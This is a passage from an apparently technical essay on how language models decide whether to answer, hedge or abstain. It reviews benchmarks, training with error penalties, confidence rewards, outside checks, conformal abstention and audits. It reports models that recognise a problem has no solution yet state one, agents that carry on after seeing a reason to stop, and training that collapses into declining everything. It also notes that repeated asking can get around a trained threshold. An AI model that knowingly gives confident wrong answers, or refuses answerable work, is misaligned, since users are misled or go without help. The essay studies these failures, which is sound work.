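| GPT-5, high effort | 39 | 49 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | 58% |

Haiku has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three because it declines most of the questions it can't answer. But it can't answer most of the questions, and more than half of the answers it does give are wrong. Jackson and colleagues classify it as a model of "higher reliability", which is true only in the sense that it often declines questions it can't answer.

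The last column shows that GPT-5 and Haiku got fewer than half of their answers right, so each must have had a threshold below 0.5 or overestimated its chances of being right. Fable 5.2's 13% fits a wide range of thresholds, because a model that knows most of the answers will make few errors even if it guesses at the rest.

Reasoning effort may affect the rate as better guesses do in the example. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. More reasoning may make the model more likely to guess. It may also turn some abstentions into correct answers, which would leave fewer questions in the group Artificial Analysis uses to calculate the rate.

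In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. Raising the confidence threshold for answering only removes answers, so it can't increase accuracy, and Astra's knowledge must also have improved. Abstention also jumped between the two models on the Arctic questions. The question set changed in October, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% doesn't show that the trend has reversed.

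Developers who want a high rank on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index can lose points when their model correctly answers a question it would otherwise have declined. According to the company's methodology page, the index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and gives 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. These components give it 7.9 + 5 × (1 − 12/21), or 10.04 points. If it answers one of the 9 declined questions correctly, it gets 8.0 + 5 × (1 − 12/20), or 10.00 points, because the same 12 errors are now a larger share of the questions it did not answer correctly. Answering a declined question correctly does not lower the net score.

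### Questions that have no right answer

If a question has no answer, *p* is zero for any answer the model gives, so any threshold above zero leads to abstention. Tests with unanswerable questions therefore mostly measure whether a model detects that a question is unanswerable and then abstains, rather than how high its threshold is.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have a false premise, some concern events after the model's training, some have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary fact. For example, a question might give a drug's dose as 5 milligrams per kilogram and ask how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers took standard problems and deleted the information before the final question.

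The 20 models tested almost always abstained on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. These results count any reply that avoids a direct answer as an abstention, including one that adds caveats. A small model labeled the replies, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time.

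Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the training made the models more accurate on answerable questions. Letting one of the reasoning models reason at greater length raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and fell on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

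There are two plausible explanations. Reasoning may raise the model's estimate of *p*, because a long chain of thought gives it the chance to invent the missing facts, and the researchers found examples of this. Alternatively, training may have lowered the threshold for answering, since rewarding only correct final answers favors guessing, just as accuracy scoring does. The models often expressed doubt in their chains of thought before giving a definite final answer, which supports the second explanation. A system prompt that described when not to answer also raised abstention without many more mistaken abstentions, so the models could evidently recognize some of the questions they had been answering but should have declined. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain.

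Software agents show a similar pattern. In their AgentAbstain test, Liu and colleagues gave agents tasks in which the reason to stop appears only after work has started. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped in 79% of these runs, GPT-5.5 in 68% and Kimi K2.5 in 49%. In about 60% or more of the failures for each of the 15 models, the agent saw the reason to stop and carried on, so better detection would not have prevented those failures.

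Later models still answer many unanswerable questions. The leaderboard site Wizwand lists results from May 2026 on two AbstentionBench datasets. In *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*, which covers math problems with no solution, GPT-5.2 abstained on 68%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on 62%. In *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA*, which covers questions whose answers had changed since training, Claude abstained on 73%, GPT-5.2 on 36% and Gemini on 20%. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 53 and 56 questions, respectively, so the gap between 68% and 62% would be three questions. The FreshQA differences are too large to attribute to small samples.

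*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot. Many of the instructions were impossible or unclear. As with earlier models, raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort made it abstain less. The six models abstained 41% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but only 3% when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

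BullshitBench tests whether models object to 100 questions that sound professional but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in code will affect customer retention. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's models did best. GPT-5.5 clearly objected to about 45% of the questions, and the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro to about 35%.

### Hedging as a third action

The rule for answering changes when a model can also hedge. Suppose that a flat answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses 3 if it is wrong, as in earlier examples. A hedged answer earns 0.6 if it is right, because the reader may hesitate to use it, and loses 0.6 if it is wrong, because the reader may check it first. Abstaining scores 0. The expected scores are

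flat answer: *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

hedged answer: 0.6*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*) = 1.2*p* − 0.6.

Hedging is better than abstaining when *p* is above 0.5. A flat answer is better than a hedge when 4*p* − 3 > 1.2*p* − 0.6, which means *p* is above 2.4/2.8, or about 0.86.

| *p* | Flat answer | Hedged answer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.40 | −0.12 | Abstain |
| 0.6 | −0.60 | 0.12 | Hedge |
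| 0.7 | −0.20 | 0.24 | Hedge |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | Hedge |
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.48 | Answer flatly |

The model with 70% confidence about the Rosenblatt award can hedge. Without that option, the threshold for answering would be 0.75, and the model would have to abstain. Hedging also replaces flat answers when *p* is between 0.75 and 0.86.

More generally, let a hedged answer earn *h* when right and lose *k* when wrong. The agent should abstain below *k*/(*h* + *k*) and answer flatly above

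(*L* − *k*) / (1 − *h* + *L* − *k*),

with hedging in between. The range for hedging exists only if *k*/*h* is less than *L*. In other words, a hedge must reduce the harm of a wrong answer by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of a right one. If it halves both, so that a right answer earns 0.5 and a wrong one loses 1.5, it is never the best choice. Whether hedging is worthwhile therefore depends on what readers do with the hedge.

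An agent with two thresholds is also hard to measure with a test that assumes only one. The agent in the table appears to have a threshold of 0.5 if hedges are counted as answers, and 0.86 if they are counted as abstentions. AbstentionBench counts caveats as abstentions. AA-Omniscience discourages hedging by asking for just the answer, and its grader gives no credit for a guess that follows an admission of ignorance. In one of its grading examples, the model replies that it is not aware who proposed a famous thought experiment, "but it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet". The reply counts as not attempted even though Ginet is the right answer. Many readers would find a short list that includes the right name more useful than no answer.

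### Whether hedges carry information

A hedge is useful only if it tracks the model's uncertainty. *MetaFaith* (2025) compared how confidently models worded their answers with how consistently they gave those answers, and found that the two mostly did not match. Asking the models to express their uncertainty helped only slightly. Prompts based on ideas about human metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, improved the match by up to 61%. Training or prompting models to give accurate confidence figures sometimes made the match worse.

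A model's wording can match its internal uncertainty and still mislead users if the internal estimate is wrong. A model that gives the same false answer every time will state it without hedging and still count as faithful. Hedges may also share the flaw of the confidence ratings described earlier, which partly reflected whether the model was going to commit to its answer.

Readers can also misjudge how reliable a model's answers are. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to read a model's answers with its usual explanations and judge how likely each was to be right. Participants overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, participants estimated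 its accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

This suggests that a well-chosen hedge can make an error less harmful, as the three-action example assumes. But the experiment measured readers' beliefs, not their actions. To set *h* and *k* for a medical chatbot, you would need to know how often a hedge leads people to check a wrong answer and how often it leads them to ignore a right one. Hedging every answer would remove the benefit, because readers could no longer use the hedges to decide which answers to check.

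### What developers say they want

OpenAI (2025) describes its Model Spec as an outline of its models' intended behavior. The first version, from 2024, included "Express uncertainty" in its list of default behaviors (reproduced in thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*). It also ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. In the 2025 version, OpenAI kept the ranking and asked models to adapt their hedging when errors could do serious harm. This guidance resembles Hill's maxim but doesn't distinguish between a low *p* and a poorly founded one. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five broad values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

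The ranking of the five outcomes doesn't determine the thresholds for hedging and answering flatly. It fits the scores in the three-action example, which are 1, 0.6, 0, −0.6 and −3, but it also fits scores of 1, 0.9, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. With the second set, the model should hedge when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.5 and answer flatly when *p* is above 0.5.

Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The constitution also describes needless caution and vague answers as real drawbacks. Like OpenAI's ranking, these requirements for calibration and helpfulness include neither a probability threshold for answering nor a penalty from which to calculate one.

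Without a stated penalty for wrong answers, most of the measurements can't show that a model departs from its developer's policy. GPT-5 gave more wrong answers than right ones on AA-Omniscience, which was a bad policy for a penalty of 1 but a good one for a penalty of 0.5. Unanswerable questions can show a departure without a stated penalty. If a model recognizes that a problem has no solution and states one anyway, it chooses a confident wrong answer over no answer, which violates OpenAI's ranking whatever the point values are. Chains of thought that express doubt before a definite answer are the best evidence of such violations, though those in AbstentionBench came from open models by other developers.

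Companies publish figures for how often their models make things up, but these measure results rather than policy and depend heavily on the test. Fortune (2026) reported that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and the figure for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available model's performance. Artificial Analysis gave 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol. Both sets of figures show a large improvement, but a reader can't use either to judge how often Astra would mislead them without knowing what kinds of questions it covers.

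### The costs of too much and too little abstention

Whether a model abstains too much depends on the penalty for errors, and changing the penalty can reverse a ranking. On the original AA-Omniscience test, which uses a penalty of 1, Claude 4.5 Haiku scores about −6 and GPT-5 about −10. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could use a penalty of 0.5, which would raise Haiku's score to about 5 and GPT-5's to about 14. GPT-5 scores higher than Haiku whenever the penalty is below about 0.83. With a penalty of 1, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness of the score.

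No single penalty suits everyone who uses a chatbot. Answering a question about the dog's weight takes its owner one more message, while a guess could cause an overdose. Someone with a search engine open loses little if the reply to a question about an engineering prize is "I don't know". A person with no other source of information loses more, and may act on a worse guess of their own. Tests that score every unanswered question as 0 treat these abstentions as equal.

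The mix of answerable and unanswerable questions matters too. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested models on both kinds, using questions about images and documents. In one comparison, a single copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 66% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on 53% of the unanswerable ones. When several copies worked in sequence, abstention on the unanswerable questions rose to 91%, but correct answers to the answerable ones fell to 46%. GPT-5's results changed in the same direction, but by smaller amounts.

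Suppose the lost correct answers became abstentions. If half of all questions are unanswerable, the sequence of copies loses 10 right answers per hundred questions and avoids 19 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if the penalty per wrong answer is above about 0.53. If only one question in twenty is unanswerable, it loses 19 right answers and avoids 2 wrong ones, which is worthwhile only if the penalty is above about 10. The real break-even points are probably lower, since the extra caution should prevent some errors on answerable questions too. Still, a developer who tuned a model on a benchmark with many unanswerable questions could easily make it too reluctant to answer for users who mostly ask answerable ones.

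## Setting the threshold by training or by an outside rule

Since models follow a stated threshold loosely at best, developers have tried other ways to impose one. They can train a model with the intended penalty, so that the threshold becomes part of its behavior. They can also get an estimate of *p* for every answer, either from the model or from a separate check, and use code to compare it with *t*.

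| Method | What the developer supplies | What comes out | How to change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with an error penalty | Questions with known answers, one penalty | An answer or "I don't know" | Train another model |
| Training with the threshold in the prompt | Questions with known answers, many thresholds | An answer or "I don't know" | Edit the prompt, in principle |
| Training to report a probability | Questions with known answers | An answer and a probability | Change one number |
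| Outside check | A confidence score, some labelled questions | The model's answer, released or withheld | Change one number |

### Training with an error penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. For questions with checkable answers, developers usually give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which favors guessing. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li change the scores to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*L* for a wrong answer. They call the method Reinforced Hesitation and train a separate model for each value of *L*.

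The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 2,538 hard problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics problems. Each figure is an average over 16 attempts per problem.

| Training penalty *L* | Implied *t* | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
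| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

Higher training penalties produced more abstention and fewer errors, but they did not produce five distinct thresholds, so the training penalty seems to set a model's caution only roughly. Compared with the model trained at a penalty of 1, the one trained at 2 gave 1.8 fewer right answers per hundred problems and only 0.2 fewer wrong ones. That raises the score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 9 points. By the averages in the table, the model trained at 1 scores best when the actual penalty is 1, 2 or 5. In a separate run without random sampling, the model trained at the penalty used for scoring did best at three of the five penalties.

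The models trained with a penalty abstained on the harder problems. The model trained without a penalty solved 88.5% of all the problems, but only 33.6% of those that the penalty-1 model usually declined. It solved 75% of those that the penalty-10 model usually declined, which is still well below the 91% needed to justify answering at that penalty.

Someone can get around a trained threshold by asking again after an "I don't know". On a set of logic puzzles, Mohamadi, Wang and Li asked a model trained with a penalty of 1 up to 64 times, stopping at its first answer. The share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and the share of wrong ones from about 3% to 7%. The added right answers outweigh the added wrong ones only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 4.

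### One model for several thresholds

Training a separate model for every penalty takes a lot of compute, so Mohamadi, Wang and Li also trained a single model on MATH, drawing one of the five penalties at random for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

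Their explanation is that a model can do fairly well by ignoring the stated penalty. Its expected reward is then the same as if every problem had the average penalty, which is 3.6 here. A single policy suited to 3.6 is easier to learn than five policies plus a rule for switching between them. Consistent with this, a model trained at a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with the penalty stated.

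Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported a similar failure in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They drew *t* uniformly between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and deducted *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. How often the trained model abstained hardly depended on *t*, and it abstained too often even at *t* = 0. The same explanation predicts this excess caution. The penalty grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, and its average over all thresholds is infinite, so a model that ignores *t* should never answer.

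Moon trained the released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model without rewards, using examples of the right decision. In these examples, the model answered if a recalibrated estimate of *p* was above the stated threshold and otherwise said "I don't know". Moon trained one version with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and a later version with 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Stated threshold | Coverage, trained on two thresholds | Coverage, trained on four |
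|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 1% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.1% |

The first version answered fewer questions at a threshold of 0.3 than at 0.5, although a model that follows the threshold would answer at least as many. The second version's coverage changed in the right direction, including at thresholds not used in its training, and it reversed its decision on only 0.1% of the questions. But it still depended on the wording used in training. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, its coverage at 0.75 rose from 6% to 93%, and the first version reacted the same way.

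These results come from one model, and those for the second version come from a single training run. Moon trained Qwen2.5-7B on two thresholds and also tested it at 0.75, a threshold it had not seen in training. At 0.75, the trained model scored better than always abstaining would, while the model without this training scored worse.

### Collapse into always abstaining

Training with an error penalty can also teach a model to decline everything. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half, and the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. Answering earns an average of 0.6 points on the first half and −1.8 on the second. The best policy is to answer only the first half, which averages 0.3 points across all questions. But answering everything averages −0.6, so if training mainly adjusts a general tendency to answer, it will make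 the model less likely to answer every question, including those it would probably get right.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, work out why the model may not recover. Let *a* be the probability that it answers, and let *v* be the internal score behind that probability, so that *a* = σ(*v*). Developers usually add a term to the training objective that pulls the model toward its original behavior. With *m* for the expected score from answering, *v*₀ for the original value of *v* and β for the strength of the pull, the force on *v* is

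*a*(1 − *a*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

The first factor multiplies both the reward and the pull toward the model's original behavior. Once the model answers only one time in a thousand, both have about a thousandth of their normal strength, and the model rarely earns a reward for a right answer. Its average reward has still risen from −0.6 to almost zero, so a developer watching the training curve would see steady improvement.

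Che and colleagues prove that this collapse happens when answering everything loses points on average and the decisions on different questions depend on a shared, bounded signal. A model that could adjust its decision on each question separately would not collapse. The proof does not cover ordinary language models, but the experiments suggest they have the same problem. Within ten training steps, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model's answer rate eventually recovered.

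A common training method also distorts the penalty. It compares several replies to the same question and divides their rewards by the standard deviation within the group. If one reply in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions, that answer's scaled reward is √7 if it is right and −√7 if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. Right and wrong answers then count equally, which moves the threshold to 1/2. A developer who sets a penalty of 3 would then train the model to answer at *p* = 0.6.

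A model that declines everything may be responding correctly to the penalty rather than collapsing. After training on medical exam questions at a penalty of 10, one of the Reinforced Hesitation models declined 99.6% of them. That was plausibly correct, because answering required 91% confidence and the most accurate of the other medical models was right on only 87% of the questions it answered. A model trained on logic puzzles at a penalty of 20 also declined everything, but this was a mistake, because declining earns 0 and the model trained on the puzzles at a penalty of 10 would have earned 0.56 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20. That penalty-10 model had itself nearly collapsed, declining 97% of the easy puzzles partway through training before it recovered.

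Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question during training and report a probability with each answer, then applying the threshold only when people use the system. In their experiments, this improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

### Training a model to report honest probabilities

Training of this kind needs a reward that the model maximizes, in expectation, by reporting its confidence honestly. Wu, Liu and colleagues derive one from the answering threshold. Suppose the model gives an answer and a probability *c* that it is right, and the system releases the answer if *c* is at least *t*. A released answer scores 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and a withheld one scores 2*t* − 1. If the true probability that the answer is right is *p*, releasing it has an expected score of 2*p* − 1, which is better than withholding it exactly when *p* is above *t*.

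No single *t* would make the model report *p* accurately, because only the side of the threshold on which *c* falls would affect its score. Wu, Liu and colleagues therefore average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The system releases the answer at every threshold up to *c* and withholds it at every threshold above. For a right answer, the first part contributes *c* and the second *c* − *c*². For a wrong one, the first part contributes −*c* instead. The reward is therefore

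2*c* − *c*² if the answer is right, and −*c*² if it is wrong.

The reward's expected value is 2*pc* − *c*², which equals *p*² − (*c* − *p*)², where *p* is the model's chance of being right and *c* is the confidence it reports. The second term lowers the reward unless *c* = *p*. With a 70% chance of being right, the model's expected reward is 0.49 if it reports 70%, and 0.45 if it reports 50% or 90%. The first term rewards the model for finding answers that are more likely to be right. A reward for accurate probabilities alone would lack that term, and a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0%.

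Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model this way on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems.

| Model | Accuracy when answering everything | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reward | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward for honest probabilities | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 |

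The small model solved far fewer problems than GPT-5, but its confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. A variant that states a probability for each step and multiplies them did about as well. Averaged over all thresholds, withholding less confident answers more than doubled the small model's ratio of right answers to wrong ones and raised GPT-5's by about 23%.

The model's probabilities were much less useful on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions unlike anything in its training. Discrimination improved from 0.56 to 0.70, but the model answered only 6% of the questions correctly and its calibration error was 0.46. With a threshold of 0.5, the system released a right answer or withheld a wrong one 54% of the time. Withholding every answer would have been right 94% of the time. Wu, Liu and colleagues call calibration a transferable skill, and the model's ranking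 of its answers partly transferred, but its probabilities were far too high to compare with a threshold.

The two kinds of training should lead to the same decisions if the reported probabilities are accurate. Mohamadi, Wang and Li compared them on MATH, using a similar reward for the model that reports probabilities. With no penalty, the two performed about equally. At a penalty of 10, the model trained for that penalty got 62.9% right and 2.8% wrong, while the model that reports probabilities got 42.7% right and 2.6% wrong.

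Part of that gap may come from round numbers. The model that reports probabilities declined 13.2% of the problems at a threshold of 0.67 and 13.3% at 0.83, so it almost never reported a probability between those values. At 0.909 it declined 54.7%, so about 41% of its reports lay between 0.83 and 0.909. If many of those reports were exactly 0.9, they fell just below the threshold, and the model would have answered those problems under a penalty of 9.

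### Checking answers from outside

The threshold can also be applied without retraining the model. Moon's version first tells the model to answer every question. In a new chat, it shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability that the model gives to "True". It then measures how often answers with a given score are right on a set of labelled questions, and uses this to convert the score into an estimate of *p*. The program releases the answer only if this estimate is above *t*. Raising *t* cannot increase coverage, because each answer's estimate is fixed.

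When the labelled questions came from the same mix as the test questions, Moon's 12 small models with the outside check answered an average of 46% of the test questions at *t* = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. Accuracy on the answered questions was 71%, 82% and 89%. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt instead, the models answered 7 to 9% at every threshold. The outside check scored clearly better than that prompt at 0.5. The differences at 0.75 and 0.9 were small, and the one at 0.75 was too uncertain to favor either method.

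The check did worse when Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA and then used it on PopQA, which has many obscure questions. At *t* = 0.75 it released 29% of the answers, and judging by its score, only about half of those were right. It scored worse than both the "I abstain" prompt and never answering. When recalibrated on PopQA and used on TriviaQA, the check was too cautious at 0.75 but still beat the prompt at 0.5. Recalibration doesn't change which answers rank highest, so the check did worse because the cutoff was wrong for the new questions.

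Estimating *p* from a score the model already produces is the check that takes the least computation. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared this method with a trained checker and with reinforcement learning, all based on Qwen3-14B. A right answer scored 1 − *t*, a wrong one −*t* and an abstention 0, so answering scores *p* − *t* on average. This is the usual scoring rule multiplied by 1 − *t*, which makes scores at different thresholds easier to average.

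The trained checker, called a selector, is a copy of the model with a small set of added weights. It learned from 8,000 question-and-answer pairs to predict whether an answer is right. The four versions trained with reinforcement learning differed in how they grouped replies, how many thresholds each question appeared with, and whether the reward used the stated threshold. Their training used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The table averages results at 0.65 and 0.85, and "best" means the version with the highest score on TriviaQA.

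| Method | Coverage, TriviaQA | Error rate among answers, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, threshold in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Recalibrated score | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 31% | 15% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

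On TriviaQA, the selector released more answers than the recalibrated score, with fewer errors. The difference was largest at *t* = 0.85, where the recalibrated score released 2 of 2,000 answers and the selector released about 420.

None of the changes to reinforcement learning helped consistently across three training runs. Even in the best version, raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage by only about 2 percentage points. A possible reason, noted by Terven and colleagues, is that training compares each reply with others to the same question. If all of them are answers, the threshold lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't affect the comparison, so the model learns about the threshold only from groups that mix answers and abstentions. Comparing reinforcement learning with the selector is also somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, which used 504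 questions while the selector used 2,000, although reinforcement learning trained for about 24 hours and the selector for about 2.

The selector, trained and recalibrated only on TriviaQA, again did poorly on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. At thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, only 54% and 66% of the answers it released were correct. The automatic grader had rejected some valid answers. After a partial review by hand, the selector's average score rose to −0.004, too close to zero to tell whether it did better or worse than never answering.

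### Conformal abstention

All of these methods can miss their target without warning. Conformal abstention has a guarantee, but it covers the number of errors, not *p*. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to a question and ask the model which of them agree. The chosen answer's score is the number of other answers that match it. The system releases the answer if its score reaches a cutoff set using *n* labelled calibration questions.

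Suppose the operator accepts a probability α that the system gives a wrong answer to a new question. Let *W* be the number of calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly at a given cutoff. The rule is to take the lowest cutoff at which

(*W* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 calibration questions and α = 10%, the system may make at most 9 errors on them. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the system also getting the new question wrong.

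The guarantee comes from comparing the chosen cutoff with the lowest cutoff that would produce at most 10 errors on all 100 questions, the 99 plus the new one. The chosen cutoff is at least as high, because it produces at most 9 errors on the 99 and at most one more on the new question. Raising a cutoff never adds errors, so if the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100, the chance that the system answers it wrongly is at most 10%. The score doesn't have to be a good estimate of *p* for this to work, and a poor score only makes the system abstain more.

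The argument requires that the new question could equally well have been any of the hundred, a property called exchangeability. A hospital that calibrates on last year's questions has no guarantee when it faces a new disease. Moon and Terven and colleagues ran into the same weakness when they changed datasets, but here it is an explicit condition.

The 10% limit is also a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers only 20% of questions, half of its answers could be wrong without exceeding the limit. Terven and colleagues draw the same distinction between this guarantee and the error rate among released answers.

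For the same reason, α does not fix an answering threshold. The calibrated model in the earlier example has a 95% chance of being right on 40 questions, 80% on 30, 60% on 20 and 30% on the last 10. If it answers everything, it will make 23 errors on average. Ignoring the small correction for sample size, a limit of 5% allows it to answer the first group and half of the second, so its threshold is 0.8. A limit of 10% lowers the threshold to 0.6. A limit of 23% allows it to answer everything, including the questions it would probably get wrong.

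The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that the operator might have drawn, and the actual set could by chance make the system look better than it is. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues discuss stricter rules, which keep the error rate within the limit except with a small probability δ. A standard version adds a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate. With 1,000 calibration questions, a limit of α = 10% and δ = 5%, the observed rate must stay below about 6.1%, while the simpler rule allows 9.9%.

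In tests with Google's Gemini Pro, the method kept errors within the limit. It abstained less than a method based on word probabilities when the answers were long, and about as often when they were short. The program that checks whether a long answer matches the reference answer needs its own cutoff. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) shows how to set both cutoffs from a single calibration set. Moon cites more recent work on conformal policies that adapt to context (Tayebati and colleagues, 2025) and on signals of doubt that need no labelled answers (Asaria and colleagues, 2026).

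### Whether any method sets *D*

An operator could make any of these methods stricter when more is at stake, for example by sending high-stakes questions to a model trained at a penalty of 10, or by requiring a reported probability of 95% rather than 75%. But that raises *t*, which rules out well-founded estimates along with rough guesses. Setting Hill's *D* would instead change how sure the system must be of the estimate itself.

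Training for honest probabilities removes the information that *D* depends on. Suppose a model's 70% is a rough guess, with 50% and 90% equally likely. Its expected reward for reporting *c* is the average of 2(0.5)*c* − *c*² and 2(0.9)*c* − *c*², which is 1.4*c* − *c*². A model certain that the figure is 70% has the same expected reward. Both do best by reporting 70%, and neither is rewarded for revealing how well founded the figure is.

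The stricter conformal rules come closer to Hill's maxim because they have a second parameter. The first, α, limits the error rate, and the second, δ, sets how sure the operator wants to be (1 − δ) that the limit holds. An operator who lowered δ as the stakes rose would be following the maxim, but only for the system's overall error rate, not for individual answers.

An operator could get closer to assessing individual answers by grouping questions by topic and tracking the model's accuracy in each group. Suppose a model has been right on 90% of the labelled questions in two groups, one with 100 questions and the other with 2,000. Subtracting the margin of error, which is larger for the smaller group, from 90% gives a lower bound on *p* for a typical question in the group. The system answers if that bound is above *t* = 0.75.

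| Labelled questions in the group | Lower bound at low stakes (δ = 10%) | Lower bound at high stakes (δ = 0.1%) | Decision at low stakes | Decision at high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.71 | Answer | Abstain |
| 2,000 | 0.88 | 0.86 | Answer | Answer |

The cases all have the same best estimate and *t* and differ only in the stakes and the amount of evidence, as Hill's theory requires. None of the studies above tests such a rule. The rule would need labelled questions on every topic and someone to judge the stakes, and it would treat all questions in a group alike, even when the model's confidence should be higher for some than for others.

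## What an audit of the threshold can establish

Suppose a developer tells a hospital that its chatbot answers only when it is at least 95% sure. An outside auditor could test three claims behind that statement:

1. Fewer than 5% of the chatbot's answers are wrong.
2. The chatbot abstains more when errors cost more.
3. The chatbot has one stable threshold, and its value is 95%.

The first claim is the easiest to check and the third is the hardest. Confirming the first is not evidence for the third, because a chatbot that knows its subject well can keep errors below 5% even if it guesses whenever it is unsure.

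### How many answers the first claim needs

If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen answers are all right is 0.95ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 59. An auditor who sees 59 answers and no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. In general, *n* answers without an error give an upper limit on the error rate of

1 − γ^(1/*n*),

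where γ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies this formula to a detector of AI-written text. To show that the rate of false alarms is below 0.1%, an auditor would need 2,995 documents without one.

The formula counts answers, so an auditor must ask a reluctant model many more questions. If a model answers 9% of questions, the auditor needs about 656 questions on average to get 59 answers, and about 800 to be 95% sure of getting them. Moon's small models answered 9% of questions at a stated threshold of 0.75 when the prompt included the "I abstain" line. They would have failed this audit, since about 16% of those answers were wrong.

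The number of answers grows once errors occur. The table gives the smallest number that still supports a 5% limit at 95% confidence.

| Errors allowed | Answers needed | Questions needed at 9% coverage | Chance that a model with a 2% error rate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
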